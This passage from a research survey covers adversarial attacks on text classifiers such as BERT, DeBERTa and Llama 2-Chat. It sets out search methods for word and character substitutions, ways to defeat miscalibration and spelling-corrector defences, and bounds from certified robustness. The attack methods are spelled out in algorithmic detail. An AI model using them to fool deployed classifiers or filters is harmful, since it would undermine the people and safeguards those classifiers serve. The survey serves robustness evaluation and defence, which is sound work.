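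More recently, Belde and colleagues took all replacements from WordNet and varied only how the attack chose the next word to replace. With no limit on the number of changed words, all 12 variants succeeded on 97% to 100% of IMDB reviews against Llama 3. Their success rates were also within two points of each other against DistilBERT, DeBERTa and T5. One combined method fell to 69% against GPT-2 and 73% against GPT-Neo, where the others reached at least 90%. This gap is hard to attribute to the order of replacement alone, because an attack with no limit can eventually try every word.

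Choosing which words to change matters much more when the number of changes is limited. The next table compares BinarySelect's halving method with deleting each word in turn. The victim model was DistilBERT on IMDB, and the query counts are averages over all attacked reviews.

| Words the attack may change | Success, BinarySelect | Success, deleting every word | Queries, BinarySelect | Queries, deleting every word |
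|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 18% | 48 | 238 |
| 5 | 17% | 27% | 66 | 247 |
| 15 | 37% | 56% | 141 | 279 |
| No limit | 98% | 99% | 504 | 433 |

BinarySelect used far fewer queries under the tighter limits, which explains part of its disadvantage. Still, a tester who allowed unlimited changes would have seen almost no difference between the two searches, which are 19 points apart when changes are limited to 15 words.

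*JevAdvBench* (September 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much search adds when the source of the altered texts stays the same. The attacked models are trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, meaning that their stated confidence should match how often they are right. One version of the attack submits only the generator's first proposal and the other runs the full search, with the same review of proposals in both. On 465 pairs of a question and an attack method, the first proposal changed 13.1% of the decisions and the full search changed 43.2%.

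The gain comes from more queries, a choice among candidates and feedback from the model. Attacks that finished within the first 24 queries, or about one round of search, already account for a success rate of 29.0%. About half of the gain may therefore come from trying several candidates, before the search can build much on earlier answers. Search matters less when a single attempt is already likely to succeed. The first proposal worked about a quarter of the time for attacks that try to hijack the model, but almost never for linguistic attacks (0.8%).

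Two searches that succeed equally often can change different numbers of words. Without constraints, repeated random choice and greedy search both fooled BERT on nearly every MR sentence, but random choice changed four times as many words. In their own benchmark, Yoo and colleagues compared the share of words changed only on texts where every search had succeeded. For BERT on Yelp with GloVe substitutes, beam search of width eight changed 3.2% of the words, full greedy search 3.4%, the genetic search 5.1% and ranked search with the unknown symbol 6.5%. The particle swarm, which had the highest success rate, changed 6.6%, about twice as much as beam search.

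## How far do attacks overstate the change needed to break a model?

An attack overstates the smallest change needed to break a model when it makes more edits than necessary, and the excess varies widely. The best character-level attack on BERT makes, on average, less than one unnecessary edit on most short texts. In long film reviews, TextFooler changes about three times as many words as a more careful search using the same synonyms.

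### Bounds from both sides

Let d_A(x) be the number of edits in the adversarial example that attack A finds for a text x, or infinity if the attack fails. As long as the example lies in the search space,

d*(x) ≤ d_A(x)

because d*(x) is by definition the minimum. The overstatement is d_A(x) − d*(x). In the earlier example with words A, B and C, greedy search made three changes where two were enough, so it overstated the smallest change by one word. If an attack fails, the inequality says only that d*(x) is at most infinity, which is true of every text. A failed attack therefore proves nothing about the model.

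A tester who runs several attacks in the same search space can use the smallest successful change found for each text as an upper bound on the change needed to break the model. Adding another attack can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

A lower bound requires a check that covers every permitted text up to some size. If no change of up to r edits fools the model, then d*(x) is at least r + 1, and together the two bounds give

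r + 1 ≤ d*(x) ≤ d_A(x)

If an attack breaks a model by changing three words, and a complete check rules out every change of one or two words, then the smallest breaking change is three words. An adversarial example with a single edit doesn't need this check, because the model classifies the unaltered text correctly and no change is smaller than one edit.

Yang and colleagues point out that finding the smallest change is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore look for better attacks to lower the upper bound on the size of that change, and faster proofs to raise the lower bound.

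### An attack that aims for few changes

Yang and colleagues' own attack, which they published in 2022, tries to find an adversarial example with as few changed words as possible. They call the method *pseudo-dynamic programming*. Dynamic programming solves a problem in stages and reuses the results of each stage in the next. Here, each stage deals with one position in the text:

1. From the texts built so far, keep the K that give the correct class the lowest probability. At the start, the only text is the original.
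2. Look ahead. Draw a few of the kept texts at random, favouring those with the lowest probability of the correct class, and try the substitutes at every position not yet considered. Choose the position where a substitute lowers that probability most.
3. For each kept text, build one version with each possible word at the chosen position, including the original word.
4. If any of these versions fools the model within the limit on changed words, return the best one. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

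If the attack kept every text and went through every position, it would build every combination of substitutes and so could not miss the smallest change. But the number of texts would grow exponentially, so the attack keeps only K of them and can miss the smallest change.

Step 3 helps keep the number of changes small. Because the original word remains an option at every position, the attack can leave a word unchanged even if it looked promising. In the A, B and C example, keeping three texts at each stage is enough to find the two-word change.

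The look-ahead uses 1,075 queries to choose the first position in a 215-word review with five substitutes per word, about as many as TextFooler uses on a whole review. Later stages repeat the test on several texts.

Yang and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler and Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack. All three could use the same substitutes, up to five per word, taken from HowNet and filtered by embedding similarity. An attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT, followed by the share of words it changed.

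| Texts | TextFooler | Particle swarm | Pseudo-dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 71.4% / 8.47% | 87.1% / 4.31% | 89.9% / 2.87% |
| MR sentences | 33.8% / 13.96% | 60.7% / 12.10% | 65.0% / 11.80% |
| SNLI pairs | 63.6% / 15.83% | 58.7% / 16.10% | 84.5% / 15.09% |

The search made a large difference on IMDB, but on MR the gap between the first and last attack was only about two percentage points, or less than half a word in a 20-word sentence.

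As in Lee and colleagues' comparison, each average covers only the texts on which that attack succeeded, and this can reverse the attacks' ranking. Suppose one attack fools a model on an easy text with two changes and fails on a hard text. A second attack needs one change for the easy text and five for the hard one. The averages are two and three, so the second attack looks worse even though it did better on both texts. On MR, TextFooler's average covers 323 sentences and the pseudo-dynamic attack's covers 621, many of them probably harder.

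Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks text by text. Their attack changed fewer words than both of the others on 498 of 1,000 IMDB reviews against BERT, and on 599 against a BiLSTM. On those reviews, even the better of the two earlier attacks overstated the smallest breaking change by at least one word. Neither earlier attack changed fewer words than both of its rivals on any review.

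On the short texts, the new attack alone changed the fewest words on only 30 MR sentences and 30 SNLI pairs. These totals probably leave out texts on which only one attack succeeded, since the new attack fooled BERT on 209 more SNLI pairs than TextFooler did. When several attacks succeed on a short text, they mostly change the same number of words. A limit of 25% allows at most four changes in a 20-word sentence, which leaves little room for unnecessary ones.

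### Counting characters

There are many more possible changes to search when an attack can edit individual characters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, a greedy attack that tries to cause a misclassification with as few character edits as possible.

Charmer treats insertions, deletions and replacements as one kind of edit. It imagines an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so "Hello" has five characters and six slots, or 11 positions in all. Filling a slot inserts a character, and emptying a character's position deletes it. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions. With an alphabet of G characters, this gives at most

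(G + 1) × (2L + 1)

texts within one edit. The sentences in SST-2 have about 214 positions on average, so an alphabet of 60 characters would give about 13,000 altered texts. A second edit to each of these would raise the number to about 170 million, counting duplicates.

To avoid trying them all, Charmer first finds the positions that matter:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, or remove the space if there is one already, and record how far the classifier's scores move towards a wrong class.
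2. Keep the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet as well as a deletion, and make the single edit that moves the scores furthest.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the edited text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 for AG News.

In the same SST-2 example, choosing an edit takes about 1,430 queries instead of 13,000. Unlike DeepWordBug, Charmer repeats its ranking after every edit. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only one position in step 2.

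The table shows results against BERT. Each cell gives the success rate and the average edit distance of the successful examples. In MNLI, QNLI and RTE, the model compares two texts, and the attacks changed only one of them.

| Texts | DeepWordBug | Charmer-Fast | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 60.51% / 11.75 | 95.86% / 4.85 | 98.51% / 3.68 |
| SST-2 | 81.39% / 3.74 | 100% / 1.74 | 100% / 1.47 |
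| MNLI | 84.88% / 2.30 | 100% / 1.23 | 100% / 1.14 |
| QNLI | 71.57% / 4.52 | 94.69% / 2.21 | 97.68% / 1.94 |
| RTE | 65.67% / 1.64 | 89.55% / 1.36 | 97.01% / 1.55 |

A tester who relied on DeepWordBug would have concluded that breaking BERT on AG News takes about three times as many edits as Charmer needed. Some of this gap comes from differences in the edits each attack allows, since each ran with its own default settings and Charmer can put any character anywhere. The two versions of Charmer give a cleaner comparison because they make the same kinds of edit. On AG News, the version that tests 20 positions needed 1.2 fewer edits on average than the version that tests one, and it had a higher success rate.

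On RTE, the faster version appears to need fewer edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that it fails on the hard texts, while the full version succeeds on them with more edits, which raises its average.

The averages also limit how far Charmer itself can overstate the smallest change. Every successful attack needs at least one edit. The average on MNLI is 1.14, so at least 86% of the successful attacks must use exactly one edit, which is the true minimum for those texts. The average overstatement on MNLI is therefore at most 0.14 edits. The same argument gives a maximum of 0.47 on SST-2, 0.94 on QNLI and 2.68 on AG News. Charmer may still be far above the true minimum on AG News because its search is greedy.

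Even when limited to a single edit, Charmer fooled BERT on 64% of SST-2 sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the success rate for one edit kept rising as Charmer tested more positions, but only slowly beyond 20 positions.

They also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open language model from 2023, with a prompt that asked it to classify the text. Because each query took a lot of computation, they used Charmer-Fast and first narrowed the search to the most important tokens, which they found by hiding each token in turn. On SST-2, this attack succeeded on 95.5% of sentences with an average of 2.55 character edits, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 50.8% with 5.24. TextFooler succeeded on 85.8%, but its word swaps amounted to 20.9 character edits.

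### Trying every small change

The most direct way to find the smallest breaking change is to try every change of one edit, then every change of two, and so on. With W words and T substitutes for each, the number of altered texts with at most r swaps is

N(r) = Σ_{i=1}^{r} C(W, i) × T^i

where C(W, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the W words. For a 20-word review with five substitutes per word, N(4) is about 3.2 million. At a thousand queries a second, checking them all would take 53 minutes. For a 215-word review, three swaps give about 205 million texts, or more than two days of queries, and four swaps give 54 billion, or about 1.7 years.

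Yang and colleagues observe that for a fixed r the number grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so a complete check remains practical when r is small. An attack can also limit the check, because once it has found a four-word change, the tester only needs to check changes of up to three words.

They ran such checks on 200 texts per dataset, which they say they chose at random. The table shows the share of texts for which no permitted change of up to r words fooled the model.

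| Texts | Model | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| MR | BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| IMDB | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not run |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | not run |
| SNLI | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |

These figures give the exact smallest change for many texts. For BERT on MR, 20% of the sentences need one word changed, another 20% need two, 16.5% need three and 11% need four. The remaining 32.5% either need at least five or have no permitted change that works.

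BERT withstood more swaps than the BiLSTM on film reviews but fewer on SNLI, where a single swap made it misclassify 71% of the pairs. Some of those swaps may have changed the correct answer.

If the two samples are comparable, the complete checks also show that the pseudo-dynamic attack overstates the smallest change on IMDB by at most about 1.4 words on average. It changed 4.52 words on average in the reviews where it fooled BERT. According to the checks, 12.7% of reviews need one changed word, 13.2% need two, 12.6% need three and the rest need at least four. Even if all the attack's failures are in the last group, the reviews where it succeeded need at least 3.1 changed words on average. TextFooler changed almost three times as large a share of the words as the pseudo-dynamic attack, so it must have overstated the change by much more.

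Checking three swaps with BERT took an average of 1.8 hours for each IMDB review that passed, and Yang and colleagues did not report results for four swaps. On MR, checking four swaps took an average of 46 seconds for sentences that passed and 257 seconds for those that failed, even though the check can stop early on a failing sentence, once it finds an adversarial example. The sentences that passed probably had far fewer altered versions to test, so some of the apparent robustness in these figures may be due to a shortage of permitted substitutes.

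### What a gradient-based attack missed

A complete check can also show how many adversarial examples an attack misses. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested small convolutional networks with both a complete check and HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose changes.

The typo tests allowed one replacement for each letter, a neighbour on the keyboard, and the word test allowed synonyms from a database of paraphrases. The limit was three changes on SST and two on AG News. The table gives the models' accuracy under HotFlip, followed by their exact robust accuracy, which comes from the complete check.

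| How the model was trained | SST, typos | SST, synonyms | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.5% / 10.3% | 71.3% / 69.8% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| With randomly altered texts | 37.8% / 13.7% | 72.7% / 71.6% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| With HotFlip's adversarial examples | 74.9% / 25.8% | 76.8% / 74.6% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| With interval bounds | 73.1% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 76.5% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

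When HotFlip could make typos, it failed to find an existing adversarial example for 26% of the SST sentences against a model with ordinary training, and for 49% against a model trained on HotFlip's own examples. With synonyms, it missed at most about 2%. An SST sentence has at most 5,136 altered versions with three synonym changes, but up to 1.4 million with three typos.

HotFlip could not change a model's classification of "you've seen them a million times", but the complete check found that replacing "seen" with "sern" changed it. The sentence has 26 letters, so it has only 26 versions with a single typo and 2,951 with up to three. HotFlip's access to the gradients did not help, because a gradient only estimates the effect of a change. A black-box attacker would have found this typo by submitting all 26 single-typo versions.

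### Proofs with interval bounds

Complete checks soon become impossible as the number of permitted changes grows. A proof of certified robustness covers all the permitted texts at once.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied a method called *interval bound propagation* to word swaps. For every position, the method takes the embeddings of the original word and its substitutes, and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate:

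l_j = min_w φ(w)_j and u_j = max_w φ(w)_j

Here φ(w)_j is coordinate j of the embedding of word w. These limits define a box that contains all the permitted words. The method then works out, layer by layer, how low and how high each number in the network can go. For a unit that computes z = Σ_j a_j x_j + b, the limits are

lowest z = Σ_j min(a_j l_j, a_j u_j) + b

highest z = Σ_j max(a_j l_j, a_j u_j) + b

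Similar rules cover the network's other operations. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

The proof can fail even when no substitution changes the prediction, because the box also contains vectors that belong to no word. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0), its only substitute has (0, 1), and the correct class wins whenever 1.5 − x_1 − x_2 is positive. The result is 0.5 for both words, so the classifier is right on both. But the box also contains (1, 1), where the result is −0.5, so the proof fails.

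The calculation also leaves out how numbers in the network depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and puts the difference between −1 and 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why LSTMs, which process a text in a long chain of steps, are harder to certify.

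To make the bounds tighter, they trained models to keep the worst possible loss low. The training objective is

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

where κ sets the balance between the two. During training, they slowly enlarged the boxes and raised κ.

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a review, with up to eight substitutes for each. The median IMDB review had 10^31 permitted versions. They used Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack to get an upper bound on robust accuracy, and interval bounds to get a lower one. The table shows both for 1,000 IMDB reviews.

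| Model | Training | Lower bound (proof) | Upper bound (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional network | With randomly altered texts | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional network | With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| LSTM | With randomly altered texts | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| LSTM | With interval bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |

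For the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, the true robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the genetic attack missed almost no examples that could be broken. For the version trained on randomly altered texts, the range is 0.3% to 35.2%. The attack may have missed many breakable examples, or the proven lower bound may be far too low, and we can't tell from these figures which.

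This attacker can make any number of swaps, so a certificate means that no breaking change exists in that search space. Proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. The tradeoff is lower accuracy on unaltered text, which fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network.

Huang and colleagues' version of the method allows a limit on the number of changes. Let x_0 be the vector representation of the original text and p_m its version with the m-th single change. For up to δ changes, they take the points

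x_0 + δ × (p_m − x_0)

together with x_0 itself, and consider the region spanned by them. A text with exactly δ changes is the average of the δ points for its individual changes, so it must lie inside the region. So must every text with fewer changes. A box would have been much larger, because it would include texts with all the words replaced at once.

Much of the region is still empty, and the bounds were very loose for models without special training. To test whether the distance between synonyms caused the loose bounds, Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together. This increased the share of texts they could certify by up to 33.2% for models with ordinary training and one swap.

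Models trained with these bounds did well in the HotFlip comparison but were somewhat less accurate on clean text. On SST with typos, clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.2%, while exact robust accuracy rose from 10.3% to 73.1%.

### Certifying a randomised classifier

Interval bounds need the network's internals and work best on small networks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used *randomised smoothing*, which needs only predicted labels and can be applied to BERT. The defender builds a new classifier around the old one. The new classifier makes many random versions of the input, replacing each word with a random member of a set of similar words, and returns the class the old classifier chooses most often.

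Let g(x, c) be the probability that the old classifier assigns a random version of x to class c. An attacker who swaps a word changes the set from which the random replacements come, but the old and new sets may share most of their words. Let q_i be the smallest share of words that the set for word i has in common with the set for any of its synonyms. If the attacker can change R words, then g can change by at most

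Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R

where the product runs over the R words with the least overlap. The attack might lower the probability of the correct class by Q and raise that of its closest rival by Q, so the prediction is safe if

g(x, y) − g(x, y_B) > 2Q

where y is the correct class and y_B is the rival. If the attacker can change two words, each with an overlap of 0.9, Q is 0.19 and the correct class needs a lead of more than 0.38. If the attacker can change ten such words, Q is 0.65 and the required lead is 1.30, which is impossible.

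Ye and colleagues nevertheless allowed the attacker to change every word. This works because they linked words through chains of synonyms and built each word's set from the 100 most similar words in its chain. When a chain has no more than 100 words, all its members share the same set, so the overlap is 1 and swapping one member for another does not change the smoothed classifier's output.

Larger sets give more overlap but blur the meaning. When Jia and colleagues chained together neighbouring words in their own 50,000-word vocabulary, 19,122 of them ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off for a convolutional network on IMDB:

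| Maximum words per set | Accuracy on clean text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. This figure applies only to the smoothed classifier and gives no lower bound for BERT on its own. In the same paper, TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. The certificates also have a small probability of error, such as 1%, because the defender estimates g from a random sample.

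Ye and colleagues proved that no one can improve the bound using only the probabilities of the two leading classes, since some classifier with the same probabilities would reach it. But the bound has to hold for that worst possible classifier, and a real one may withstand much more change than the bound guarantees. Results also depend heavily on the task. On Amazon reviews, smoothing certified only 24.9% of the texts, though this was more than the 14.0% and 12.4% that the two interval methods certified.

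### Certification since 2023

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) later extended smoothing beyond synonym swaps in *Text-CRS*, certifying LSTM and BERT classifiers against attackers who also reorder, insert or delete words. Each operation needs its own kind of random noise. For example, the defender randomly blanks out words to cover deletions and adds random numbers to the word vectors to cover insertions. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. Their survey of earlier methods includes four that analyse a network's internals, one of them designed for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. According to the survey, all four restrict the number and size of the network's layers.

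Methods that analyse the network were still dealing with small models in 2026. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, published in June, train LSTMs and convolutional networks so that their output changes little and smoothly when the word vectors change. If M_j is the largest possible slope of the output in coordinate j, and T_jk is the largest possible rate at which that slope changes along coordinate k, then moving the input by δ changes the output by at most

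Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_{j,k} T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

This inequality could certify a text if the bound were smaller than the classifier's margin. But the paper's headline "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7%, for a convolutional network on Yahoo questions, is an upper bound on robustness rather than a certificate, because it is the share of attacked texts on which a particle swarm attack failed.

That percentage also covers only questions the model had classified correctly. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so about 57% of all questions were both classified correctly and safe from this attack. Every earlier defence in the comparison has lower accuracy under attack than clean accuracy. If those under-attack figures cover all questions, the group's previous method is ahead with 67.3%.

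Every certificate also holds only for the changes the defender listed. Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonyms, which a defender usually does not have. The proof does not cover an attacker who uses even one synonym or typo missing from the list.

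## Can a model look robust only because the attack was weak?

A model can look robust only because the attack was weak. In one experiment, a classifier kept 54% accuracy under TextFooler, but fell to 18% once the attacker rescaled the classifier's scores, which left its predictions unchanged. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so anything that makes the search fail will make the model look more robust, even if just as many adversarial examples exist.

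### Confidence that hides the differences between scores

The experiment comes from Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. A neural classifier first computes a number for each class, called a *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the logit of class c, and T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A low temperature pushes the probability of the leading class towards 100%, and a high one pushes all the classes towards equal probability. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class leads, so the model makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples.

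Suppose a review's "positive" logit is 3 points above its "negative" one. Deleting one word reduces the lead to 2, and deleting a different word instead reduces it to 2.8. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 95.3% to 88.1% with the first deletion or 94.3% with the second, so the attacker can see that the first word matters more. At a temperature of 0.1, all three probabilities are so close to 100% that they round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, and both deletions appear to have no effect.

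Raina and colleagues describe the remaining signal as noisy. For both PWWS and TextFooler, they compared word rankings with and without extreme model confidence, and found average rank correlations of only 0.28 and 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. Rounding is the likely cause for TextFooler. The texts were film reviews with two classes, and in that case, if the arithmetic is exact, changing the temperature cannot change how words rank by how much deleting them lowers the probability.

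An attacker who can see the logits can undo the effect:

1. Choose a new temperature that makes the model's probabilities fit a set of labelled texts as well as possible. This is a standard way to calibrate a model.
2. Run the attack on the rescaled scores.
3. Submit the resulting texts to the original model, which gives them the same labels.

This worked well on overconfident models but not on an underconfident one, whose average confidence was 50.00007%. For that model, Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective on a separate set of texts. The search takes longer and requires many similar queries, which a commercial service might notice.

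The table shows accuracy under attack on short film reviews for DeBERTa, a model related to BERT. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after rescaling. Accuracy on unaltered text was always between 87.9% and 89.0%.

| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.4% / 31.4% | 17.8% / 17.8% | 20.4% / 20.5% | 20.1% / 20.1% |
| Same model, made overconfident | 37.7% / 31.4% | 54.4% / 17.8% | 59.3% / 20.5% | 65.6% / 21.6% |
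| Same model, made underconfident | 31.2% / 31.4% | 21.0% / 17.8% | 25.2% / 20.9% | 32.2% / 22.0% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 33.7% / 32.4% | 47.2% / 18.8% | 53.0% / 21.4% | 59.1% / 21.1% |
| DDi adversarial training | 39.2% / 31.8% | 56.5% / 18.4% | 61.1% / 23.1% | 66.7% / 22.9% |

On AG's News, making the model's scores overconfident raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. Its predictions stayed the same, so none of the gain was real robustness.

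The last two rows show that developers can create the illusion by accident. In *adversarial training*, a model learns from attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. DDi, a version of this method from image classification, seemed to make DeBERTa about three times as accurate under three of the four attacks, but almost all of the gain disappeared after rescaling. Raina and colleagues traced the problem to gradient normalisation, which makes every training step the same length. The steps normally shrink as a model becomes more confident in the right answers, so keeping them the same length probably explains why the model's confidence keeps rising.

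A black-box attacker may not be able to rescale the scores. With two classes, an attacker can recover the difference between the logits from the probabilities, up to a constant factor, but only if the service returns enough digits. If it returns exactly 1, the difference can't be recovered. The attacker can still use a label-only attack, which a change of temperature does not affect. Transfer attacks are also possible but worked less well here. TextFooler's examples for the ordinary model left the DDi model with an accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 18.4% after rescaling.

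Raina and colleagues also trained a model at a temperature of 200, which requires larger differences between its logits to fit the data. Accuracy under TextFooler, measured after rescaling, rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point. They call the gain genuine. Rescaling does rule out one kind of false robustness, but all four attacks in the test were greedy, and a better search might still remove some of the gain.

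### Spelling correctors and the typos they expect

A defence can also hold against every typo in its tests and fail against slightly different ones. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a neural spelling corrector in front of the classifier. The corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so scrambling the middle of a word does not change the network's input. It uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word, has fallback rules for rare and unknown words, and passes the corrected sentence to the classifier.

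A single well-chosen character edit lowered the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. A typo corrector raised it to 75%, more than commercial-style spell checkers or adversarial training did. But a corrector that recognised more words did not always protect the classifier better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the corrector's *sensitivity*, roughly the number of different outputs an attacker can get from one word by varying the typo. Each different output gives the attacker another chance to mislead the classifier.

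*Robust Encodings* (2020) reduces that number by grouping words that typos could turn into one another. The classifier learns from the groups instead of the words, so many different misspellings produce the same input.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the original tests of both defences restricted the attacker with five rules:

- Do not change the same word twice.
- Do not change the first character of a word.
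- Do not change the last character of a word.
- Do not change words of fewer than four characters.
- Change only lowercase English letters.

They attacked both defences with Charmer, their greedy character-level attack, on SST-2 sentences. With all five rules in force, Charmer succeeded on 96.7% of sentences against BERT alone, 70.3% against BERT with the corrector, and 0.96% against BERT with robust encodings. They then dropped one rule at a time.

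| Rule dropped | Success against the corrector | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| First character stays | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Last character stays | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| No word changed twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No short words | 74.6% | 0.96% |

The jump from 0.96% to 98.09% thus came from letting the attacker use or change characters other than lowercase letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give inserted and deleted spaces as an example of what the original tests left out, although TextBugger had used inserted spaces since 2018. A space can split a word in two, which leaves a defence that handles one word at a time with two unfamiliar fragments to interpret. Without any of the rules, Charmer succeeded on every sentence against both defences.

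This differs from the problem of extreme confidence, where an overconfident model has adversarial examples within the search space but the attack fails to find them. Robust encodings removed most of the adversarial examples that Charmer could find under the five rules, but they did not protect against attacks that broke those rules, which a spammer has no reason to follow.

The rules help keep altered text readable, since people can usually read a word whose first and last letters are in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for an attack on a sentence classifier to damage a word if the sentence keeps its meaning. That is reasonable, but a new first letter can also turn one word into another, so some of the additional successes may not be valid adversarial examples. The defences also reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences, from 92.4% to 88.5% with the corrector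 and to 83.9% with robust encodings.

### Searching with gradients

A tester with access to the model's internals can use a white-box attack to check whether a black-box search missed something. HotFlip, from 2017, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap:

change in error ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the vectors of the old and new word or character, and ∇L is the gradient of the model's error at e_old. The estimate is fast to compute but approximate.

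GBDA, from 2021, doesn't choose words straight away. It gives every position a probability distribution over the model's whole vocabulary, adjusts the probabilities by following the gradient, and then draws texts from them. This takes a lot of time and memory. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, reduce the cost by allowing only substitutes that a masked language model suggests. Their attack also learns which positions to change:

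1. Give each position i a probability z_i of being changed, and each of its substitutes a probability of being chosen. The z_i may add up to no more than k, the permitted number of changes.
2. Draw 20 altered texts according to these probabilities, calculate the gradient for each, and take the average.
3. Adjust the probabilities in the direction that lowers the loss, and move them back into the permitted range if necessary.
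4. Repeat from step 2.

The update for the positions is

z ← Π(z − ηg)

where g is the average gradient, η is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted values. The loss has two parts. One penalises substitutes that make the text less fluent. The other is

max{ Z_y − max_{c≠y} Z_c, 0 }

where Z_c is the logit of class c and y is the class the model originally predicted. It reaches zero as soon as the text fools the model, after which the attack works only on fluency. Because it uses logits, a near-certain probability should not hide the differences between texts.

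Unlike a greedy search, TextGrad can undo an early choice. In the earlier example with words A, B and C, it could first raise the probability of changing A, then lower it and raise the probabilities of changing B and C.

### Results against robustly trained models

Hou and colleagues tested TextGrad on versions of BERT that other researchers' methods had made more robust. Two of these methods, ADA and MixADA, add adversarial examples to the training data, and the other four alter the word vectors during training. The table gives attack success rates on RTE, a task in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. "Greedy" is a ranked search that uses the same substitutes as TextGrad.

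| Training method | TextFooler | Greedy | HotFlip | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 62.4% | 63.9% | 30.1% | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| MixADA | 65.6% | 73.5% | 25.3% | 75.3% | 87.0% |
| PGD-AT | 56.2% | 58.6% | 29.6% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| FreeLB | 63.4% | 68.9% | 46.9% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| InfoBERT | 68.4% | 71.4% | 28.7% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| ASCC | 49.4% | 55.0% | 33.7% | 34.7% | 67.5% |

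The comparison between TextGrad and greedy search is the most informative because both attacks choose from the same substitutes. TextGrad's success rate was 9 to 16 percentage points higher, so a tester with only the greedy results would have overestimated the robustness of all six models. GBDA did slightly better than TextGrad against ADA and InfoBERT, although Hou and colleagues describe TextGrad as the most successful attack in every setting.

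On SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on at least 89% of the sentences against each of the six models. But its lead was sometimes very small. Against ASCC it reached 92.0%, while the Bayesian attack of Lee and colleagues, which uses no gradients, reached 91.7%.

The stronger search helped most when the attacker could change only a few words. Against ordinary BERT on SST-2, with at most 5% of the words changed, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of sentences and greedy search on 18.0%. When the limit was 30%, TextGrad succeeded on 95.8% and greedy search on 90.1%.

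Hou and colleagues also used attacks for adversarial training. The next table gives BERT's SST-2 accuracy on unaltered text and under each of four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
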